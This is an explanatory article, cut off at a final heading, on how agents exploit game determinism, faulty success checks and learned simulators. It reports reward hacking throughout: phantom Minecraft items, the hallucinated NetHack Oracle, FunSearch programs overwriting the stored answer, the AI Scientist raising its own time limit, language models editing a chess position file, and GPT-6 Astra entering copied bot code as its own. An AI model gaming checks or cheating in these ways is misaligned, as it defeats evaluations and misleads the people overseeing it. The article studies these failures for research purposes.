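With a seed of 7, the first calculation gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next gives 33, which leaves 1. The full sequence is 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then it returns to 7.

Suppose the game does this once per frame, and a chest contains a rare sword if the number is 12 or more when the player opens it. A player who opens the chest on frame 6 (counting the seed as frame 0) always gets a 5 and an ordinary item, even though the sword seems to have a one in four chance. If the player waits one more frame, the number is 12 and the chest contains the sword. The next two frames also give the sword, so the player has a twentieth of a second to press the button.

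Some games generate a new random number only when an event, such as a step or an attack, requires one. Waiting doesn't change the next number in these games, so the player has to use up unwanted numbers, perhaps by taking an extra step.

Pokémon Emerald uses the same kind of formula with larger numbers:

*x* ← (1,103,515,245*x* + 24,691) mod 2^32

Pokémon Emerald starts its random number generator from zero whenever someone switches it on, whereas its predecessors, Ruby and Sapphire, take their seed from a clock in the cartridge. The next two numbers in Emerald are always 24,691 and 3,917,380,458. Because the game updates the number every frame, about 60 times a second, the Pokémon a player meets depends on how long the game has been running. Players use a program to list the frames that would produce the Pokémon they want, then press the button when a timer reaches one of them. About one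 Pokémon in 8,192 has a rare "shiny" colouring, so suitable frames come a little over two minutes apart on average. A player who misses can usually tell from the Pokémon that appeared how many frames off they were, and correct the timer.

Speedrunners of Pokémon Red and Blue do something similar to catch a strong Nidoran early in the game. They save, restart the console, and follow a rehearsed series of steps and button presses so that the random number generator produces the number they need.

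Tool-assisted speedrunners can look for better luck without knowing the random number formula. They reload a saved state, wait one frame and see whether the outcome improves. If waiting seven frames produces a critical hit that ends a battle 40 frames sooner, the run gains 33 frames. But a small change early in a run can make the game use one more or one fewer random number, which changes the random outcomes that follow. The speedrunner may then have to redo the rest of the run.

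### The Brute

In early Atari benchmarks, the same sequence of inputs always earned the same score. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to train agents on its games, started each game in the same state every time. An agent could therefore play well without reacting to the screen.

Machado and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how well a program could do by exploiting determinism. Their program, the Brute, keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each one earned. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. It treats every sequence as a separate situation, so what it learns at one point in a game doesn't help it at a similar point later. But in a deterministic game, it needs to try an action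 only once after a given sequence to know exactly what will happen.

They compared the Brute with two learning methods after 50 million frames. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen how valuable each action is. The other, Sarsa, used hand-designed descriptions of the screen.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
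| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, and also beat Sarsa on both. It lost to both learners on the other three games. The Brute had done better in an earlier evaluation that used a different procedure, beating the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

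### Sticky actions

Sticky actions are the remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed. On every frame, there is a 25 percent chance that the software ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. The chance that a new action starts exactly *k* frames late is

0.25^*k* × 0.75

(The paper's formula swaps the two probabilities.) Three quarters of actions start on time, and the average delay is a third of a frame, which a human player would hardly notice. But a memorized sequence with 50 changes of action has about a one in 1.8 million chance of playing out exactly as recorded.

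The Brute's scores fell by 62 to 96 percent on the four games where it had scored more than a point or two. DQN lost at most 11 percent and Sarsa at most 19 percent, so most of what they had learned did not depend on exact repetition.

Researchers had already tried making the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. This leaves only 31 possible starts, and everything after the start is still deterministic. In Freeway, the delay makes no difference. Machado and colleagues also warned that an agent could still exploit a bug that needs perfect timing, and gave Q\*bert as an example. The million-point player sometimes triggered the bug despite such delays.

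Replacing some actions with random ones would also disrupt memorized action sequences, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump sends the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can release the joystick before the character lands near the edge, so the old action has probably stopped before it can make the character jump off.

### A predictable order of trials

Randomizing one part of a task doesn't help if another part stays predictable. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation, so the networks couldn't inherit the answers. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input.

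Lehman and colleagues explain that the experiment always presented food and poison alternately. A network only had to remember whether its last meal had been good or bad and do the opposite next time. Randomizing the order solved the problem. The small generator above has a similar weakness, because its numbers alternate between odd and even. If a game used them to toss a coin, with even numbers as heads, the results would always alternate between heads and tails.

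### Go-Explore

Sticky actions are meant to stop agents from exploiting determinism, but an optimizer can also use determinism to find a solution and then learn to cope with randomness. Go-Explore, an algorithm developed at Uber AI Labs, does this in two phases.

In its first phase, Go-Explore builds a collection of places it has reached in the game. The original version shrank the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels, so that similar-looking situations counted as the same place. The algorithm repeatedly picks a place, restores the saved state, presses buttons at random for a while, and adds any new places it reaches. For each place, it keeps the best list of inputs that leads there. By restoring states, it solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than it would have by replaying the inputs.

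Like a tool-assisted run, the resulting list of actions works only if nothing in the game changes. In the second phase, Go-Explore trains a neural network on several of these lists while adding randomness to the game. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, which starts training near the end of a recording and works backwards.

*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported average scores far above the previous best of 11,347. The highest came from a version whose first phase also used the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, though the final network's only input was the screen.

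| Montezuma's Revenge, average score | Without game information | With game information |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018, random delay at the start | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| December 2018, trained and tested with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2020, tested with both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

*First return, then explore* reports the 2020 scores. The second row shows how much the original networks depended on precise timing. With sticky actions, the better version scored 85 percent lower but still beat every earlier method.

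On the day the first results appeared, Irpan (2018) objected in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* that the comparison was unfair because the previous best method had faced sticky actions and Go-Explore had not. Irpan was more concerned that Go-Explore restored saved states during training, which makes exploration much easier but isn't possible in many real problems.

Irpan also doubted that adding randomness later would always work. On an archery range with a tiny target worth 100 points and a large one worth 50, the best plan without wind is to aim at the tiny target. If wind reduces the chance of hitting it to 10 percent but leaves an 80 percent chance of hitting the large one, the tiny target is worth 10 points per shot on average and the large one 40. An algorithm that solves the windless version first then spends the windy phase practising shots at the tiny target, which is now the wrong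 choice.

In reply, Lehman, Clune and Stanley distinguished randomness in the final test from randomness during training. They agreed that the test should be random. But if a simulator is available, they saw no reason not to make it deterministic for training, as long as the finished robot or agent is reliable. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases and acknowledged that they had not yet tested Go-Explore with randomness throughout training.

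The 2020 results answer the first objection, since scores with sticky actions were higher than before. The evidence on the archery problem is mixed. Between the first and second phases, scores rose from 24,758 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge but fell by 43 percent in Gravitar and 26 percent in Venture. Solutions that depended on determinism would produce such a fall, although the paper doesn't establish the cause.

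A later version of Go-Explore trained with sticky actions from the beginning and had to return to each place by playing instead of restoring a saved state. With information about the game, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The approach can therefore work without saved states, but this score is about an eighteenth of what the version with saved states achieved. The two versions also differ in other ways, so saved states may not account for the whole gap.

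The highest scores probably didn't rely on the game's treasure-room bug, although many of the first-phase runs without game information used it. In the 2018 tests, the networks with game information solved 29 levels on average, scoring about 16,000 points per level, and one reached level 159. An agent that stayed in a treasure room would not have advanced through so many levels. The levels after the third are nearly identical, so an agent that can finish them can keep scoring until time runs out.

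### Memorization, luck and skill

A high score in a predictable game can come from memorizing a sequence, controlling the random numbers or playing well. Changing the seed helps distinguish these. In the chest example, changing the seed from 7 to 3 makes the sequence begin 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8. A player who memorized "wait seven frames" now gets an 8 and an ordinary item. A player who knows the formula and the new seed waits two frames and gets the sword. A skilled player who knows neither finds the sword a quarter of the time and plays well with whatever is in the chest.

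A program can combine skill with memorization. Irpan describes an agent that scored about a million points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with a human record of 266,330. Whenever it completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them the next time it reached that level. Without the replays, it scored about 25,000. It needed some skill to finish each level once, but memorization accounted for most of the score.

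Controlling luck is harder to detect in a learning agent. In a deterministic game, a slight hesitation before an attack can lead to a better random number, and training will reinforce the hesitation even though the agent has no information about the generator. The agent may also react to the screen, which makes it look skilled. To measure how much it depends on favourable numbers, researchers would have to test it with many seeds not used in training.

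Whether current benchmarks add randomness depends on what they measure. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the current standard versions of the Atari games use sticky actions by default, which means that the agent's previous action has a 25 percent chance of being repeated in place of its new one. The offline settings of *SpeedrunBench* depend on exact repetition because, as in tool-assisted speedrunning, the task is to find one sequence that works. A fast result therefore shows that the agent can search well, but not that it could finish the level if an enemy started somewhere else.

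In the benchmark's online setting, the agent can respond to bad luck. A language model's choices can also vary between attempts, but this doesn't change the game's seed. Random numbers affect every battle in Pokémon, so a fair comparison between two models would need several runs of each from different seeds.

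## Gaps between the game and the code around it

To train an agent on an existing game, researchers write code, called a wrapper, that connects the two. The wrapper determines what the agent sees, which actions it can take, when an attempt ends, and whether it counts as a success. The game and its wrapper together make up the training environment.

The game and the wrapper can each work as their programmers intended and still be mismatched. Most problems come from the success check, because the wrapper has to determine from a few numbers or symbols whether the agent succeeded, which a human player would simply know. The agent earns the same reward for any situation the check accepts, including those the researchers wouldn't count as success. If an untrained agent really succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and satisfies the check falsely once in 1,000, about 99 percent of its early rewards come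 from false successes, and training reinforces the behavior that produced them.

Speedrunners exploit a similar gap when they count reaching the closing credits as finishing a game. In Super Mario World, the credits warp lets players reach the credits without playing most of the game, although they know they are skipping it and can put such runs in a separate category.

Three environments show how the disagreement arises:

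| | StarCraft II battles | Minecraft | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Nearby soldiers and terrain | The screen | The screen, text messages and the character's condition |
| Actions | Move, attack, heal or stop | Mouse and keyboard | The game's typed commands |
| Goal | Destroy the enemy army | Make a diamond pickaxe | Find a character called the Oracle |
| What the wrapper checks | Whether the enemy army is dead | Whether certain items are in the inventory | Whether a neighbouring character looks like the Oracle |

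### Winning by leaving the battle

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns the strategy game StarCraft II into 14 small battles. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in computer player controls the other side. In the simplest scoring option, the agents receive +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and running out of time counts as a loss.

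The agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their troops, so that the built-in player took over and fought for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. The team discovered the trick only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

The wrapper should have checked who was giving the orders as well as who won. Leaving the area takes only a few movement commands, whereas winning properly requires several agents to learn to fight and to coordinate. Leaving could also raise the reward considerably. If the same program commands two identical armies, each should win about half the time, for an average reward of 0, while a team that always loses gets −1. A graph of the average reward would show a steady improvement whether the agents were learning to fight or to leave the area.

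In StarCraft II, an idle soldier normally fights back when an enemy attacks it, even without orders, so an agent could have won some fights by standing still. Besides fixing the code at the boundary, Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents modified soldiers that don't respond automatically.

When the researchers rewarded damage as well as wins, agents facing enemies with regenerating shields let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Rewarding only wins removes this flaw, but agents then receive the same reward however they win.

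### Items that nobody crafted

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than twenty.

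Making a diamond pickaxe requires a long series of other items, so the researchers rewarded those too. A crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace each earned 1 point. An iron pickaxe earned 4 points and a diamond pickaxe earned 8. Players craft items by combining materials, and they need a crafting table to make any of the tools.

The agent found a way to collect some of these points without making anything. When a player clicks on a recipe in Minecraft's recipe book, the game lays out the ingredients. If the player closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the finished item can show up in the inventory anyway. This uses no materials, and the player can't do anything with the item. Dharna and colleagues explain that the game doesn't count this as crafting, but the reward code counted it as obtaining the item.

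This display error is harmless to a human player, but a phantom crafting table earned the agent the same reward as a real one. The reward covered only one table per attempt, so if the code counted the phantom, the agent earned nothing for later making a table that worked.

A real table is still the better choice in the long run because it lets the agent make tools, but the training settings heavily discounted later rewards. Each reward counted 0.1 percent less for every frame of delay, and the game ran at 20 frames per second. A point earned one minute later was therefore worth 0.999^1200, or about 0.30 points, and one earned five minutes later was worth about 0.0025. An agent that rarely went on to use its table had almost no incentive to choose a real one.

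This may be why a different starting point helped. The researchers trained one version of the network further on videos of the beginning of the game, when players gather wood and make their first tools. Even before reinforcement learning, this early-game model made crafting tables 2.5 times as often as the general model, so it had more chances to learn what a real table is for, and it didn't fall into the trap. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discouraged it from straying too far from the human behaviour it had learned.

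The early-game model earned about 25 points per attempt, compared with 13 for the general model. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of attempts and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent.

It is unclear how much of that difference was due to phantom items. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that the trap was the main reason the general model failed to learn even the first steps towards a pickaxe. However, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the general model learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and failed only when it had to smelt the ore. Mining iron ore requires a working stone pickaxe, which requires a working table, so the trap can't have stopped that agent at the first step. The two accounts may describe different experiments, or the agent may have made real tables but phantom furnaces, which would earn the point for a furnace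 but be useless for smelting. *VPT* suggests a simpler reason, that the general model was too unlikely to try smelting in the first place.

The check should have required a crafting event for anything players have to craft, and the game already distinguished these events from phantom items. Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the researchers noticed the problem, and they don't report fixing the check. Starting from the early-game model avoided the problem but didn't fix it. An agent that already knows how to make better tools can still create a phantom table, but it would lose much larger rewards later.

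### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player explores randomly generated levels drawn with letters and symbols. The NetHack Learning Environment, a wrapper that many researchers use, includes a task in which the agent has to find the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The journey is long and dangerous, and the task gives no reward along the way.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to guide an agent with a language model that never played the game itself. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "You find a hidden door", and asked which one suggested better progress. They turned its answers into a second reward and trained the agent on both rewards together.

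The agent completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of attempts, averaged over ten training runs. (Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent.) No earlier method had made real progress on the task without recordings of human play. But when the researchers looked at how the agent completed the task, they found that it almost never left the first level.

Instead, the agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold and ate it. While a character hallucinates, every monster looks like a randomly chosen one, and its appearance keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed next to it without attacking, even if it was attacked. When the monster looked like the Oracle, the wrapper ended the task and gave the reward.

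A rough calculation shows why this could work so often. If the game chooses evenly among 400 appearances on every turn, a single monster has a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle on any given turn. Over 200 turns, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (399/400)^200, or about 39 percent. The agent stopped fighting because it has to keep both itself and the monster alive for that long.

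The game was working correctly, since hallucinations are supposed to mislead the player. The mistake was in the wrapper, which checked the neighbouring character's appearance instead of its identity. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this by adding a condition that the agent must not be hallucinating. Under the new check, the agent succeeded less often than it had under the old one, but it still found the real Oracle more often than the other methods did. Checking the character's identity would have been a more general fix, because it would also rule out any other way of disguising a monster.

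Earlier agents probably missed the trick because it takes skill. An agent that dies after a few hundred turns is unlikely to find a yellow mold, kill it, eat it and survive the next encounter. The language model's preferences encouraged fighting and survival, and an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the exploit. The researchers had also changed the environment so that agents could eat more of the items they carried. This may have made eating easier to learn, but the trick involves eating a fresh corpse, so it isn't clear that the change mattered.

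Small changes could also make the exploit disappear. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. A team that used only the second wording could have published a good result without learning that the check was faulty.

### When the agent can reach the wrapper

The StarCraft, Minecraft and NetHack agents could only send commands to the game. A language-model agent that can also open files or use the internet may be able to affect the code that measures its success.

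A program written by a language model can also exploit the scoring code if the two run together. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems, then scores them automatically. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers when the scorer expected real ones. These programs exploited a poorly written check, much as the Minecraft agent did. Another program found where the computer had stored the correct answer and changed it to one that was easier to match.

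The AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments, could run its code for at most two hours. In one attempt, its experiments took too long, and the system edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another, it added a command that made the program start itself repeatedly until it crashed.

In the best-known example involving a game, a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, researchers asked language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, and let them type commands on the computer running the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was losing. In early results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in more than a third of its runs and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally tried it only after the researchers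 told them normal play wouldn't work.

These models are now old, and the results in MIRI's review were mixed, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models are better or worse in this respect. In a StarCraft competition in October 2026, a leading model still took a shortcut of this general kind.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

In StarSkirmish, each language model has an hour to write a bot, a program that plays StarCraft. The bots then compete against one another and against bots written by people. On October 3, GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), the model downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen developed in 2020, and entered Stardust's code as its own.

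Kai McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, restored an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra's code, removed the copied parts and let the model continue. A few hours later, McPheeters reported that the repaired bot could beat top competitors.

A separate test shows how much a model could raise its win rate by downloading a strong bot's code instead of programming its own. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first among the language models, but the model's bots won only 7 percent of their games against three of the best human-written bots, including Stardust. An exact copy of Stardust should win about half its games against the original.

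A search for the highest win rate would also lead to copying, so there is no need to explain it by the model's feelings, as the title of Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) does. Programmers routinely reuse one another's code, but copying was a breach here because the competition was meant to test how good a bot the model could write.

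### Which part failed

One way to separate these cases is to record all the player's inputs, then replay them in a fresh copy of the game with the same starting conditions.

| Case | Result of the replay | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert's million points | The same million points | The game |
| Minecraft's phantom table | A table that the player can't use | The success check |
| The edited chess position | No win, because the moves alone didn't produce the position | The model's access to the file |
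| The copied StarCraft bot | The same wins | The rules or controls on outside code |

In Q*bert, the agent used only the joystick and exploited a bug in the game. The Minecraft agent also used only the controls it had been given, but the wrapper recorded a success that had not happened in the game. The chess models acted outside the game.

Speedrunners who run their own code in Super Mario World change the console's memory, which can have a similar effect to a chess model editing the file that contains the position. But the speedrunners do it through the controller, so anyone can send the same button presses to an unmodified console and get the same result. The chess model changes the position from outside the game, since editing a file isn't a chess move.

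The copied bot, Stardust, is harder to classify because it sent legal commands to an ordinary copy of StarCraft, and any games it won were real wins. An organiser couldn't tell from a match replay that GPT-6 Astra hadn't written the bot, and would need a record of how the model made it. McPheeters keeps such a record for every run in the benchmark.

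## Simulators that are themselves learned from data

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. The games and physics engines in the earlier cases instead follow rules that people wrote. Researchers use learned simulators when a system is hard to describe in code, such as a towel that a robot has to fold, or when a conventional simulator is too slow.

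Training starts with recorded transitions, each made up of a state *s*, an action *a* and the state *s*′ that followed. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which means minimizing

loss(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *θ*)

where the sum runs over all the recorded transitions. The finished network then takes the place of the game or robot, and each state it predicts becomes its input for the next step. Researchers call attempts inside it imagined runs, and they use the scores to improve the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning or evolution.

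A learned simulator's loss is computed only on recorded transitions, so it doesn't penalize wrong predictions anywhere else. Suppose a robot's recordings show it crossing an open floor but never touching a wall. The rule "a step to the right adds 10 centimetres" fits all of them, but a network that learns it will let the simulated robot walk through walls. If there is more reward on the other side, training a policy in this simulator will steer it towards the walls, where the simulator has no data.

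Errors also build up because each prediction depends on the one before. Suppose every step adds a new error of 1 millimetre and multiplies the existing error by *g*. After *n* steps the total, in millimetres, is

(*g*^*n* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

If *g* is 1.05, the error is 1.3 centimetres after 10 steps and 2.6 metres after 100. If *g* is 0.95, the error never exceeds 2 centimetres. A test of single-step predictions would show an error of 1 millimetre in both cases.

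### The Doom experiment

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. They then used three networks:

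- A vision network, with about 4.4 million parameters, compresses each picture into 64 numbers.
- A memory network, with about 1.7 million parameters, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. Its internal state carries information about what has happened so far.
- A controller, with only 1,088 parameters, chooses the action from the 64 numbers and the memory network's internal state.

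The memory network was the simulator. An evolution strategy improved the controller's survival time inside it, without running the game or drawing any pictures.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved to make it disappear. This was an engine exploit, because survival was the right goal and the trick doesn't exist in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller had access to the simulator's internal state, much as a tool-assisted speedrunner can watch a game's memory. It could learn which movements led to states in which fireballs don't form.

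To make such tricks harder, the researchers made the simulator more random. The memory network gives several possible futures with a probability for each, and the program draws one. A temperature setting, *τ*, makes the chance of drawing each future proportional to *p*^(1/*τ*), where *p* is its original probability. It also changes how much the details vary within each future. Suppose there are only two possible futures, and the one in which a fireball forms has a 20 percent chance. At a temperature of 1.15 that chance rises to 23 percent, and at 1.30 to 26 percent. At 0.5 it falls to 6 percent, and at 0.1 to about one in a million.

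Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) reports results for agents trained at five temperatures and tested in 100 actual games. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
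| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never shoot. Almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score, so the agent has no reason to learn to dodge. In the actual game, it did slightly worse than random play. At higher temperatures, the agent has to dodge, and tricks that rely on an exact response from the network often fail.

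Too much randomness also hurts training. The fireballs become so erratic that the agent sometimes dies through bad luck, so good and bad policies score more alike and it is harder for the agent to learn. The agent trained at 1.30 played more cautiously, and its scores were lower on average but varied much less.

The simulator failed to keep track of the number of monsters, yet the agent trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 beat the top score on the leaderboard. The researchers could identify the best temperature only by testing agents in the actual game, where the agent with the highest simulated score performed worst.

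### The ANYmal D audit

Random play suited Doom because it usually ended in an early death, so the recordings contained plenty of failures. Recordings of a competent robot may contain none, a case that *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) investigated in November 2026.

The audit concerns the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Fifty times a second, it predicts 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the angle of each joint. The release includes a trained model and 10,000 rows of data covering 200 seconds of simulated walking. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls.

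Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs matched the released code exactly, and trained new copies on the released rows. Singh then trained walking policies inside these copies and tested them "in physics", meaning in a physics simulator rather than on a robot. Singh built the test model of ANYmal D by hand in MuJoCo because the simulator that had produced the recordings needed hardware Singh didn't have. The makers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so a competent policy could walk in it.

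The policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes. Inside those simulators, at most one of 512 episodes had ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true movements leading up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. The failed policies had also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the makers' policy did.

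Policies trained in the released model did better. One fell in 10 percent of episodes in a pilot test, and two more averaged 37 percent in the main test. Yet the released model was no better at predicting falls, and missed all eight that Singh checked. Its policy had stayed much closer to the data, though still 1.9 times as far from it as the makers' policy.

The released model differed from the three rebuilt ones in at least two ways. Its makers report training it on 6 million transitions, about 750 times as many as Singh used. It also makes five predictions at each step, and policies lose reward when these disagree. Singh added this penalty to a simulator trained on the small data set and produced two policies, one that stood still and one that fell in every episode. The penalty alone was not enough to produce a working policy, although the audit doesn't establish how much of the difference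 between the models came from the extra data.

### Penalizing uncertainty

The penalty relies on the fact that networks trained on the same data usually agree where they had many examples and disagree where they had few. If *u*(*s*, *a*) measures the disagreement, the policy trains on

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* *u*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A method called MOPO works this way, while another, MOReL, stops an imagined run once the disagreement passes a limit. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that these methods keep the policy close to what the recordings already cover, which limits what it can learn.

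The size of the penalty is another problem. Singh found that disagreement in the released model ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps (1 would be perfect), but understated their size by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100. If *λ* is right for the first step, the penalty after 100 steps is only about a fifth of what it should be. The disagreement is too small partly because the five predictions come from networks that share 89 percent of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated, but their disagreement still greatly understated the errors.

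A penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million transitions from the MuJoCo model, including many from policies that fell. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately, and imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributed part of this failure to too little training and mistakes in how the simulator scaled its data, so the experiment isn't a fair test of whether recordings of falls help.

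*HaWMPO* (2026) describes a variation for robots that learn inside video models. A separate network scores how unreliable each stretch of an imagined run is, and the method gives unreliable stretches less influence on training.

### Shorter runs and fresh data

Keeping imagined runs short also limits errors. In the earlier example with *g* = 1.05, stopping after 10 steps instead of 100 reduces the error from 2.6 metres to 1.3 centimetres. But if every short run starts at the beginning of a task, the policy gets no training on the later parts.

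*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot arms inside a video model with about 5 billion parameters, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action. Some runs begin just before a point where the policy has failed. If the model had to predict everything up to that point, it could drift and show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss. Shorter runs help less against errors that a policy can exploit in a single step, such as a missing wall.

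Researchers also return to the real system for more data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the cycle of data collection and training for harder tasks, although one round was enough for Doom. A simulator that is trained once and never updated fails most often on states that a changed policy visits, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Jiang and colleagues trained their first video model on 1,500 recorded attempts for each group of benchmark tasks, improved the policy inside it, and then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy to correct the model.

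They compared the result with WMPO, an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator. The table shows average success rates.

| Test | Before training in a video model | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO benchmark, one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO benchmark, all demonstrations | 88.1% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Franka robot arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
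| AgileX robot arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

LIBERO is a hand-written simulator, but the two arms are physical robots, each tested in 90 trials per method. Reinforcement learning with the same 2,500 attempts but no video model raised the first figure only to 44.6 percent. WoVR also uses a better video model than WMPO, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shorter runs or of fresh data.

The new data should include failures. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares video models trained on different recordings of a robot arm. Models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show success, often predicted success when the real robot missed or dropped the object. The researchers then let a robot play with bowls, blocks and towels for 30 hours, largely unsupervised, and trained a model on the recordings. Training policies further inside this model raised their success rates on the real robot by up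 to 65 percent.

Policies improved less inside the model trained on demonstrations, and some got worse in reality because they exploited failures that the model wrongly treated as successes. But the researchers were surprised that such errors didn't do more harm. They also found that random variation in the model's predictions helped policies cope with unfamiliar situations, which fits the Doom results.

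### Training the simulator against a policy

A policy trained for reward may reveal only some of a simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues, who judge a simulator by its largest error in any policy's value, proposed a method in May 2026 that searches for those errors directly. It repeats three steps:

1. A network called the critic estimates where the simulator's predictions differ most from reality.
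2. A policy earns reward for reaching those places in the real system, where it collects new data.
3. The simulator trains on the new data, and the critic looks for the errors that remain.

In a small example, an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blows. Random movement rarely produces data from the gap, so the first simulator predicts the wind incorrectly. The critic identifies the gap, the next rounds collect data there, and the final simulator predicts the wind correctly.

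On five simulated control tasks, the method's errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than those of ordinary training in regions where the motion changes abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. The method can be less accurate elsewhere. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in regions of abrupt change fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

A separate test on four tasks used only the finished simulators to train new policies. Policies trained in simulators built with the new method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks. Those trained in a simulator whose data came from an ordinary reward-seeking policy failed on three.

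Each simulator in that test needed a million steps in the "real" system, which was MuJoCo. An ordinary reinforcement learner could probably solve such simple tasks directly in that many steps, so the method would be more useful if many later policies could share one simulator. It would also be difficult to use on a robot that breaks when it falls.

### Repairing a simulator from preferences

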